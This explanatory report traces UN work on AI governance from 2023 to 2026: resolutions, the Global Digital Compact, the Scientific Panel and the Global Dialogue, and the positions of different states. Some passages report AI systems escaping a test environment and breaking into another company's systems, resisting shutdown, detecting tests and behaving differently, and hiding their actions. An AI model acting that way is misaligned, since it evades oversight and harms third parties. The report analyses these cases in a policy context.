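- a network of training centres offering expertise, computing power and data
- a global fund to help countries that could not otherwise afford these things
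- a framework of common principles and standards for AI training data
- a small AI office, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the rest.

The case for the standards exchange was that the main international bodies were issuing many more AI standards without agreed definitions of words such as "safety" and "fairness". The number of their AI standards had risen from three in 2018 to 117 by June 2024.

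The experts had smaller models in mind for the fund, such as ones that could train farmers in their own language. They thought it unrealistic to promise every country the computing power that even rich countries and companies struggled to get.

### Why the experts did not recommend an agency

Guterres had said in June 2023 that he would favour an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the body's terms of reference included considering a new agency. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

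The members decided against an agency that could monitor AI, verify that states kept their promises and enforce rules. They concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments did not have "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation. They also wanted to propose things the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

They compared AI with several fields that already had international institutions, and found that none matched it closely:

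- **The IAEA** helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully if they accept its safeguards. Nuclear programmes need particular materials, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide. The experts expected AI weapons to be neither.
- **The International Civil Aviation Organization** sets safety standards that countries enforce by restricting access to their markets. But civilian aviation is easy to separate from military aviation, and general-purpose AI is not.
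- **CERN**, the European particle physics laboratory, pools money and talent for basic research. The experts thought AI needed a more distributed approach.
- **The Financial Action Task Force** has no treaty behind it, but countries and companies that ignore its recommendations on money laundering damage their reputations.
- **The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** had the most direct influence on the recommendations, as a model for the scientific panel.

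The argument against copying the IAEA is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because training frontier models takes scarce chips and very large data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than software.

The body left open the possibility of creating an agency later. It suggested that governments might need one if developers came close to building AI that nobody could control or contain, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". It warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, but for now it recommended only that other experts keep watch. It left member states to decide when to start formal talks on an agency. When OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, governments had no agreed way of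 judging whether the incident was serious enough to start those talks.

The experts were probably right that governments had little appetite for an international AI agency. The United States and Russia have since told the Security Council that they oppose international oversight of AI, and an agency without American and Chinese support could not inspect the leading developers. But governments' lack of appetite is not evidence that an agency is unnecessary. Three of the 39 experts, including a co-chair, worked for companies that the agency might have supervised, though they could not have decided the matter alone.

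### The American and Chinese resolutions

The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265, 2024), was the UN General Assembly's first on AI in general. China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311, 2024), is about helping countries to get the skills, equipment and institutions they need.

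| | 78/265, 21 March 2024 | 78/311, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | United States | China |
| Sponsors | 55 on the first draft, later more than 120 | More than 140 |
| Opening verbs of the numbered paragraphs | "Resolves" 2, "calls upon" 2, "encourages" 3, others 6 | "Resolves" 1, "calls upon" 6, "encourages" 5, others 3 |
| Military AI | Excluded by definition | Expressly excluded |
| Firmest request to states | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Cooperate to remove obstacles to access |
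| Follow-up | No report requested | A report by the Secretary-General |

The US ambassador told the Assembly that the United States had discussed its draft with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The first 55 sponsors included Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa as well as America's allies, but not China, India or Russia. More than 120 other states eventually sponsored or backed the resolution, Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

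Most of resolution 78/265 concerns development. In it, the Assembly resolves to close the gap between countries with and without access to AI, and to promote AI that speeds progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. One paragraph has 17 suggestions for safe and trustworthy AI, including testing systems before release, letting users report weaknesses and incidents afterwards, and labelling AI-made content "where technically feasible". The G7 had put very similar ideas into its Hiroshima code five months earlier. The American resolution brought them to the whole UN membership in weaker form, since it only encourages states to promote such measures, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

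In the resolution's firmest paragraph, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Each government decides which of its systems fit that description.

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the United States had joined 27 other countries and the EU in warning of catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI. Resolution 78/265 does not mention biological weapons or losing control of AI. On such dangers, the Assembly recognised only that badly designed or misused AI could cause accidents and add to threats from malicious actors. The resolution mentions large language models once, in a passage on protecting linguistic diversity.

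China's resolution is narrower. In it, the Assembly encourages rich countries, and poorer ones that can, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It also encourages governments to include AI in national development plans. "Calls upon" is stronger than "encourages" in UN language, and China's text uses it more often. But only one of the six paragraphs that begin with "calls upon" addresses member states by name. Three address UN bodies and other organisations, and two address "the international community", which leaves it unclear who should act.

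The United States and China also used almost the same words for different purposes. In the American resolution, the Assembly recognises a need for cooperation towards a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", while in the Chinese one it calls on the international community to provide such an environment. China probably had American restrictions in mind. After the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution without a vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Neither resolution would force a country to share technology, since both provide for transfers only "on mutually agreed terms".

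Only the Chinese resolution included any follow-up. The Assembly asked Guterres to report, at its session beginning in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, but gave him no extra money for it. It did not ask him to check whether other countries had helped.

Both resolutions exclude military AI, which made them easier to accept. The exclusion depends on how people use a system rather than on what it can do, so a government could follow every suggestion in 78/265 when its hospitals use a model and ignore them all when its army uses the same model. The Assembly took up military uses in separate resolutions, which it had to put to a vote.

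### What adoption without a vote shows

The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote. No state objected strongly enough to request one, so there is no voting record to distinguish reluctant governments from enthusiastic ones.

Governments had less reason to object to the AI resolutions of 2024 than to the Assembly's December 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which Russia and India voted against. The 2024 resolutions left regulation to each country, excluded military uses and cost nothing. Governments' agreement to them is better evidence that the texts harmed no one's interests than that governments agreed on how to govern AI.

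The Assembly also spent little time adopting the resolution. It spent most of its 21 March meeting on racial discrimination, and proclaimed an International Year of Peace and Trust and an international day against organised crime.

The number of sponsors is a better measure of support, because a government has to choose to add its name. By that measure, both resolutions were popular, and the United States and China each accepted the other's. But sponsorship doesn't bind later governments. The American text describes the UN as contributing "uniquely" to global consensus on safe AI. Eighteen months later, a new American administration told the Security Council that it totally rejected international oversight of AI.

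### Negotiating the Global Digital Compact

Guterres had proposed the Compact in 2021 as an agreement on digital technology in general. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations. One of the Compact's five objectives dealt with AI, and the others covered topics such as internet access, the digital economy and data.

In April 2024 the two countries circulated a first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. It included proposals for a panel, a dialogue, a fund and a UN office, five months before the Advisory Body recommended them. A revised draft followed in May and a second revision on 26 June.

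| | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Fund | UN office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Reports every six months, with early warnings if needed | Yearly, with experts from AI safety institutes, companies and civil society | $100 million | A dedicated office for digital technology |
| May | Also covers other new technologies; no set schedule | A yearly "contact group" of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | $100 million | Built on the technology envoy's office |
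| June | AI only; yearly reports | Yearly, among member states | No amount | A "lean" office |
| Adopted in September | An "independent" panel; schedule left for later | Alongside existing UN meetings | Options for voluntary financing | A proposal for an office |

In May the negotiators dropped the panel's early warnings, and in June they also removed its task of helping to develop common methods for assessing AI. The loss of early warnings matters most for frontier AI. A panel that reports twice a year and can issue warnings in between could influence governments while a risk was developing, whereas a yearly report would often describe models that companies had already replaced.

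The dialogue lost much of its focus on safety. In the first draft, its participants would have promoted safety standards developed through the AI summits that began at Bletchley. In the May version, officials would have discussed safety frameworks. By June, member states would only share "emerging best practices on AI governance". Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* describes the new wording on the dialogue and fund as "lighter".

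The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change. One plausible reason for the change to the dialogue is that few developing countries had AI safety institutes, so a meeting built around those institutes would have given rich countries most of the influence. The June draft gave all member states a place and required geographic balance on the panel.

The negotiators strengthened some provisions. In June they added a commitment to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI, which stayed in the adopted text. They also changed the description of the UN's role in AI governance from "central" in April to "vital" in May and "critical" in June. Governments would at first have committed to "adhere to" UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but by June they only had to take it into account.

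In July the facilitators tried to finish the talks with a silence procedure. Under this procedure, a text counts as agreed unless governments object, and negotiators reopen only the disputed parts, according to the DNS Research Federation. The version the facilitators used, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), narrowed the fifth objective from emerging technologies to AI.

The draft Global Digital Compact failed to win consensus on 16 July. Those that objected included the EU, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). It is unclear how many of the objections concerned AI.

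Outsiders found the last stage hard to follow because the facilitators did not publish the draft, as they had with earlier ones. Civil society groups complained about this three days after the deadline in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). Global Radar knew the draft's contents only from a leak. Governments made the final compromises among themselves, although the Compact's first draft had promised cooperation with "all stakeholders".

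### The Summit of the Future and Russia's amendment

Leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. The Pact is a non-binding agreement on 56 actions, with the Compact as an annex. Just before the adoption, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed an amendment to add that governments should direct the UN's work and that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria supported Russia.

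The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

The 143 votes were for a procedural motion, so they don't show that 143 governments liked the text on AI. Many may only have wanted to protect a deal that had taken months to negotiate. Russia's amendment was not about AI in particular, and the UN Charter already bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters. But the amendment is consistent with Russia's statements to the Security Council in 2023 and 2026 that AI should stay under the control of individual states.

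The Pact also covers military AI, which the Compact leaves out. According to Just Security, governments in Action 27 backed the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and agreed to keep assessing the risks of other military uses. They did not agree to ban or limit any.

The Compact's main result on AI governance was a promise to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would meet alongside existing UN conferences. Governments left the details to later negotiations, to be led by one developed and one developing country. The Assembly settled those details in August 2025 in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

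Leaders from poorer countries welcomed the Compact mainly for what it might do for development. The vice president of Côte d'Ivoire and the president of Sierra Leone praised it in the General Debate that week. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in the same debate of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and an unprecedented concentration of power in a few AI companies, but the Compact gives the UN no means of breaking up that concentration.

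### What states accepted and what they left out

The Advisory Body published its final report three days before the summit, too late to change the Compact. Its members had been consulting governments for months, and one of them, Amandeep Gill, was the UN's technology envoy, so they were well placed to know what governments might accept. Where the report and the Compact agree, the experts may have adapted their recommendations to the negotiations rather than influenced them.

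| The experts recommended | The Compact contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly, quarterly and special reports | A panel, with its reporting schedule left for later | Accepted |
| Dialogue twice a year, with voluntary sharing of incidents | A dialogue, but nothing on incidents | Partly accepted |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to work together | Diluted |
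| Network of training centres | Promises of partnerships and use of existing programmes | Diluted |
| Global fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary financing | Diluted |
| Framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Mostly dropped |
| AI office | A proposal for an office for all digital technologies | Accepted with a broader remit |

The new office, which opened in January 2025, grew out of the technology envoy's office, so creating it required little new money. The fund would have needed donors, and governments would not put the $100 million proposed in early drafts into the final text. That was less than the £100 million that Britain alone had given its AI taskforce in 2023.

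Sharing information about incidents would have cost far less. The experts wanted this sharing to be voluntary. It would have given governments some evidence on whether AI's risks were becoming serious enough to justify an agency. Two years later, all four outside speakers at the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI asked for better incident reporting.

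## How do the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue work?

The Scientific Panel assesses research on AI for governments but may not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI governance without making rules. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. In 2026 the Panel published a broad preliminary report and a brief on AI agents. The Dialogue met once that year, in Geneva, and its chairs ended the meeting with a summary.

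### Resolution 79/325

Governments promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and took almost a year to agree on the details. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which had begun in New York by January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

One dispute was over how much influence governments should have on the Panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a small role in guiding the Panel's administration and a bigger one in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Countries agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies,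 and of UN agencies that compete for mandates and donors' money.

The negotiators also made the exclusion of military AI more explicit. The second draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third draft, of 24 June, made clear that the resolution did not apply to military uses. The Panel has since taken this to exclude autonomous weapons and military uses of chemical and biological technology.

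In the final text, the UN General Assembly asks the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel can report, for example, that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require outside tests. It reviews existing research and does no experiments of its own. It can also publish thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. These briefs restore something close to the early warnings that negotiators cut from the draft Compact in 2024. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel now calls it an "early-warning system".

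The resolution has several safeguards for independence:

- The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, for three years, and none may work for the UN.
- No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so.
- One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

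The Assembly did not specify which interests would disqualify a candidate, and it did not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also did not explain how the Panel should write its reports or settle disagreements. Oweke attributes this vagueness to governments' failure to agree on more detail.

The Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. It asked Guterres to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations, which the UN must make public. At a press conference, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN was talking about running out of money in July 2026, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres answered that he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, according to the UN. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Losing one or two of them could seriously disrupt the Panel's work.

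The Dialogue meets once a year alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. It includes speeches by senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions on themes that two co-chairs choose. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, help for developing countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. The co-chairs then write a summary in their own name, so governments do not have to negotiate or adopt anything.

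### The appointment of the members

The UN invited applications for the Scientific Panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guterres called the result "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding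 of AI".

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members. The Inquirer quoted her as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Six months earlier, the same American administration had let the resolution that created both bodies pass without a vote, though it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote no. The resolution's adoption by consensus was therefore a poor guide to American support for the Panel.

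Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about its Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Mexico and the developing countries' group regretted that there had been a vote at all. Britain's representative asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China's representative wanted them to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

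### The preliminary report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Its members met in person once, for three days in Madrid that April, and held more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July.

The report covers seven domains:

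| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a particular task brings measurable gains, if local services can make use of it |
| The economy | AI speeds up well-defined tasks, but the effect on whole economies is unclear |
| Security, systems and the environment | The same skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders |
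| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI can persuade people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages badly or not at all |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure their real-world effect |

The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. The panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, acting may be too late.

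Part of the problem is that tests of AI have become less reliable. Models may have memorised the answers during training, and many now score almost perfectly on standard tests, so the scores cannot be used to tell which of them is more capable. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Developers design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

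On loss of control, the members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These findings are much stronger than anything the Assembly has adopted on the subject.

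According to the report, in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Much of the report covers more ordinary uses of AI, and this material includes some of its most useful evidence. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48 percent, and a version that gave hints and led students through the steps improved them by 127 percent. But students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test, and the version with hints reduced this harm. A government deciding whether to put AI in schools would learn more from these results than from a general finding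 that AI has benefits and risks.

Some of the evidence conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish studies found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, but could not say how AI would affect employment overall. They were also unsure how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether existing governance instruments work.

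The members did not keep strictly to evidence. For example, they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is close to a policy recommendation. Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The resolution does not stop him from drawing conclusions that the Panel may not draw.

### The brief on AI agents

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Two days later, Bengio briefed ministers at the Security Council.

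The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to it: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

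The immediate lesson the members drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security around the models would not be enough, because more capable agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. It pointed to methods that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

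Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the Panel's choice of this case and to how it framed it. They argue that the break-in was a failure of oversight by the company, but that the Panel treated it mainly as a fault in the models. In their view, this presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical problem and neglects established liability rules, which can make companies pay for the damage they cause.

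They have a point about emphasis, since the press release mentions neglected cybersecurity but not who should be liable for it. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a company can be careless with a model that also has a dangerous tendency, and a court could hold the company responsible without finding out why the model behaved as it did. The choice of case is easier to defend. In July the Panel had named the environment and child safety as possible subjects for briefs, but it had also planned to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and few issues were more pressing that summer.

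### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel published its report. Its home page featured Guterres, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, and one head of government, Prime Minister Luc Frieden of Luxembourg. The page also advertised leading figures from AI companies, universities and civil society. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

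The proposed themes included AI's social and economic effects, unequal access to AI, and safe and trustworthy systems. In an interview before the meeting, Tammsaar said two countries had almost all the frontier developers and that developing countries feared they might never catch up. Ressa thought the UN was the body that could deal with AI, but asked, "will its Member States move?" Both comments appear in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

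Governments made little progress toward agreement in Geneva. In their summary, published in September, the co-chairs noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The same commentary credits the first co-chairs with keeping all member states on board, which took careful work even on the choice of themes. Coalitions and initiatives also formed around the meeting.

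The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would still not be binding, but the task is harder because governments would have to negotiate them, which they did not have to do for the Geneva summary.

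The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, so governments could end or change the Panel before its current members' terms expire in February 2029.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The Scientific Panel works quite differently from its model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC):

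| | Climate panel | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Scientists write the reports; governments approve the summaries for policymakers | The 40 members |
| How fast it reports | Six to seven years for each round of assessments | Every year, with briefs in between |
| Who uses the findings | Countries negotiating under a climate treaty | The Global Dialogue, which negotiates no treaty |

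**Approval.** Governments help decide which questions the IPCC studies, review its drafts and approve the summaries. This gives them a chance to weaken the wording, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. Neither governments nor the UN need to approve the Scientific Panel's reports. The Panel's members represent only themselves, and the preliminary report expresses "broad consensus" among them without committing each member to every point.

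The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could change a report's wording and approve it, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. That might have given governments more reason to accept the findings without letting one or two objectors block them. The Assembly's resolution did not include such a council. The United States would probably have opposed findings it disliked anyway, but other governments might have felt more bound by a text they had helped to approve.

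Reports on the IPCC's schedule would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI, and even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In July the Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The Panel works quickly, so its publications get less checking than the IPCC's. IPCC drafts go through several rounds of review, while the Panel had four months for its first report. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, and the Panel published its brief on agents as an "advance unedited version". This seems reasonable for a warning about current events, but a government should treat such a brief as an early expert judgement, not a settled finding.

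Negotiators regularly use the IPCC's findings in talks under the UN's climate convention, but AI has no equivalent treaty. The Panel presents its reports to the Dialogue, which the UN describes as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. The 2027 review of the Compact is the closest thing to a negotiation that would use the reports.

The UN's AI panel could lead to a treaty, as the IPCC did for climate change. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, four years before they adopted the climate convention. But climate negotiators had an obvious quantity to limit, greenhouse gas emissions, and governments have not agreed on anything comparable for AI.

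### Criticisms and replies

The American complaint about the selection is partly fair. Under the resolution, Guterres had to consider governments' nominations and balance regions and sexes, so expertise was never the only criterion. Guterres replied that the 40 members were chosen after an independent review of all the candidates by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. But all three belong to the UN system, and the digital office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The UN has not shown whether it passed over better candidates for political reasons.

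A panel chosen only for technical achievement would probably have had far more American and Chinese members, and fewer who know how AI performs in poor countries. It might also have had less influence with the governments meant to use its reports.

Some members have ties that could affect their judgement. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke, who doubts that the Panel can be fully insulated from the industry. The Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs the council that advises his government on AI strategy. To guard against such influence, the UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and serve in a personal capacity. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. Publishing the disclosures would make these safeguards more convincing, because outsiders could then compare a member's interests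 with the Panel's findings.

Tucker and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Panel's working methods, criticising its "structural opacity". UN staff, including nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, helped to produce the preliminary report. The UN says that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on the content.

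Another criticism is that the Panel duplicates the *International AI Safety Report*, the review of research begun at Bletchley that Bengio also chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. The UN replies that the Panel's work is ongoing, "unlike one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". This reply is weak because the safety report had already reached its second full edition in 2026. The Panel cites that edition as its source for the evidence dilemma, one of the Panel's central ideas.

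The safety report is about the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the Panel also studies farming, schools, languages and jobs. The Panel also answers to more countries, since every UN member could vote on its membership and its chairs must report to all of them. The two overlap on frontier risks, where the Panel has so far added mainly a quick analysis of one incident and a wider audience, rather than new evidence.

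The Panel also has no power over AI companies. It cannot inspect a model, demand records of an incident or delay a release. The UN replies that the Panel was never meant to regulate anyone, which is also the best answer to the American charge of overreach. But the lack of power affects the science too, because when companies keep their test results private, the members have to rely on what others have published, like any other researchers.

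## Which countries wanted which forum, and who was left out?

Governments mostly preferred forums where they had influence. China and most developing countries wanted the UN to lead on AI because every state has a vote in the General Assembly. The United States worked through both the UN and the G7 under President Biden. Under President Trump, it rejects global governance of AI but makes narrower arrangements, including one with China. Britain started a separate series of AI summits in 2023 and now wants an agreement in the G20. By mid-2024, 118 of the UN's 193 members had not joined any of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN.

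### The United States

Biden told the 2024 General Debate that there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than AI, Just Security reported. His administration supported the G7's Hiroshima code, signed the Bletchley declaration and drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. With Morocco, it also led a Group of Friends, an informal UN group of about 70 countries. American companies led the field, so the United States had a lot to lose from rules others wrote without it, and the texts it helped write were not binding.

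At the UN General Debate in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping.

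Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration at the Security Council in 2025, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. American officials still took part in the G7 ministers' talks on frontier AI in 2026. They seem willing to discuss risks as long as no international body gains authority over American companies.

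### China and Russia

China is not a member of the G7, but at the UN it can seek the support of developing countries. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 emphasised national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. According to Natorski, the initiative also treated states as the only actors in international cooperation on AI, which would leave companies and campaigners without a formal role.

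About 40 states, mainly developing countries, joined workshops on the initiative, but China did not publish a full list. China and Zambia also lead their own Group of Friends at the UN, on helping countries build AI capacity. Natorski says it has about 80 members in one place and about 100 in another. The initial sponsors of the 2024 resolutions were similarly divided, with mostly rich countries backing the American one and developing countries backing the Chinese one.

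China has also created its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2025, along with an action plan on global AI governance, according to Fudan University. The proposal did not win formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

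Caixin Global (2026) reported that the new organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and is outside the UN system. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No G7 country signed. Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organisation could compete with the UN's own work. Most of the signatories named by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs are deputy prime ministers or other ministers.

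Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the founding agreement as a treaty, which makes it more formal than almost anything the UN or the G7 has produced on AI. But its stated aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" would not by itself require members to regulate companies. The organization is smaller than the G7's Hiroshima Friends Group, although China, its host, complained about "exclusive small clubs" in 2023.

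Russia wants governments to decide by consensus, which would let it block anything it disliked. Natorski finds that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus have consistently opposed AI-related resolutions in the General Assembly. Russia and Iran also repeatedly tried to obstruct the negotiations on UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation. But Russia joined the Shanghai organisation, so it accepts some new AI institutions, at least intergovernmental ones that the United States does not lead.

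### The European Union and France

The EU has taken part in nearly every forum. It already has a binding law, the AI Act, so its companies could be at a disadvantage if other countries' rules were much looser or conflicted with its own. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, told the General Debate in 2024 that an international framework would "promote progress" and keep competition healthy.

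European governments also used the Council of Europe to write the convention on AI and human rights. The Council's 46 members drafted it with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Any state may apply to join the treaty, but no African country helped to write it.

France wanted common rules under the UN, but also wanted to build its own frontier models. In the 2026 debate, President Macron said that every region should have its own computing power and language models. He also wanted governments to be able to audit AI models themselves instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", though many countries could not afford to build models or audit them.

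### Brazil and the G77

The G77 group of developing countries said in 2023 that the Global Digital Compact "must be a States-led process" in which all states took part fully and equally. Such a process would protect the group's interests, because G77 members have a large majority in the General Assembly and because companies and campaign groups, many of them from rich countries, would have less influence.

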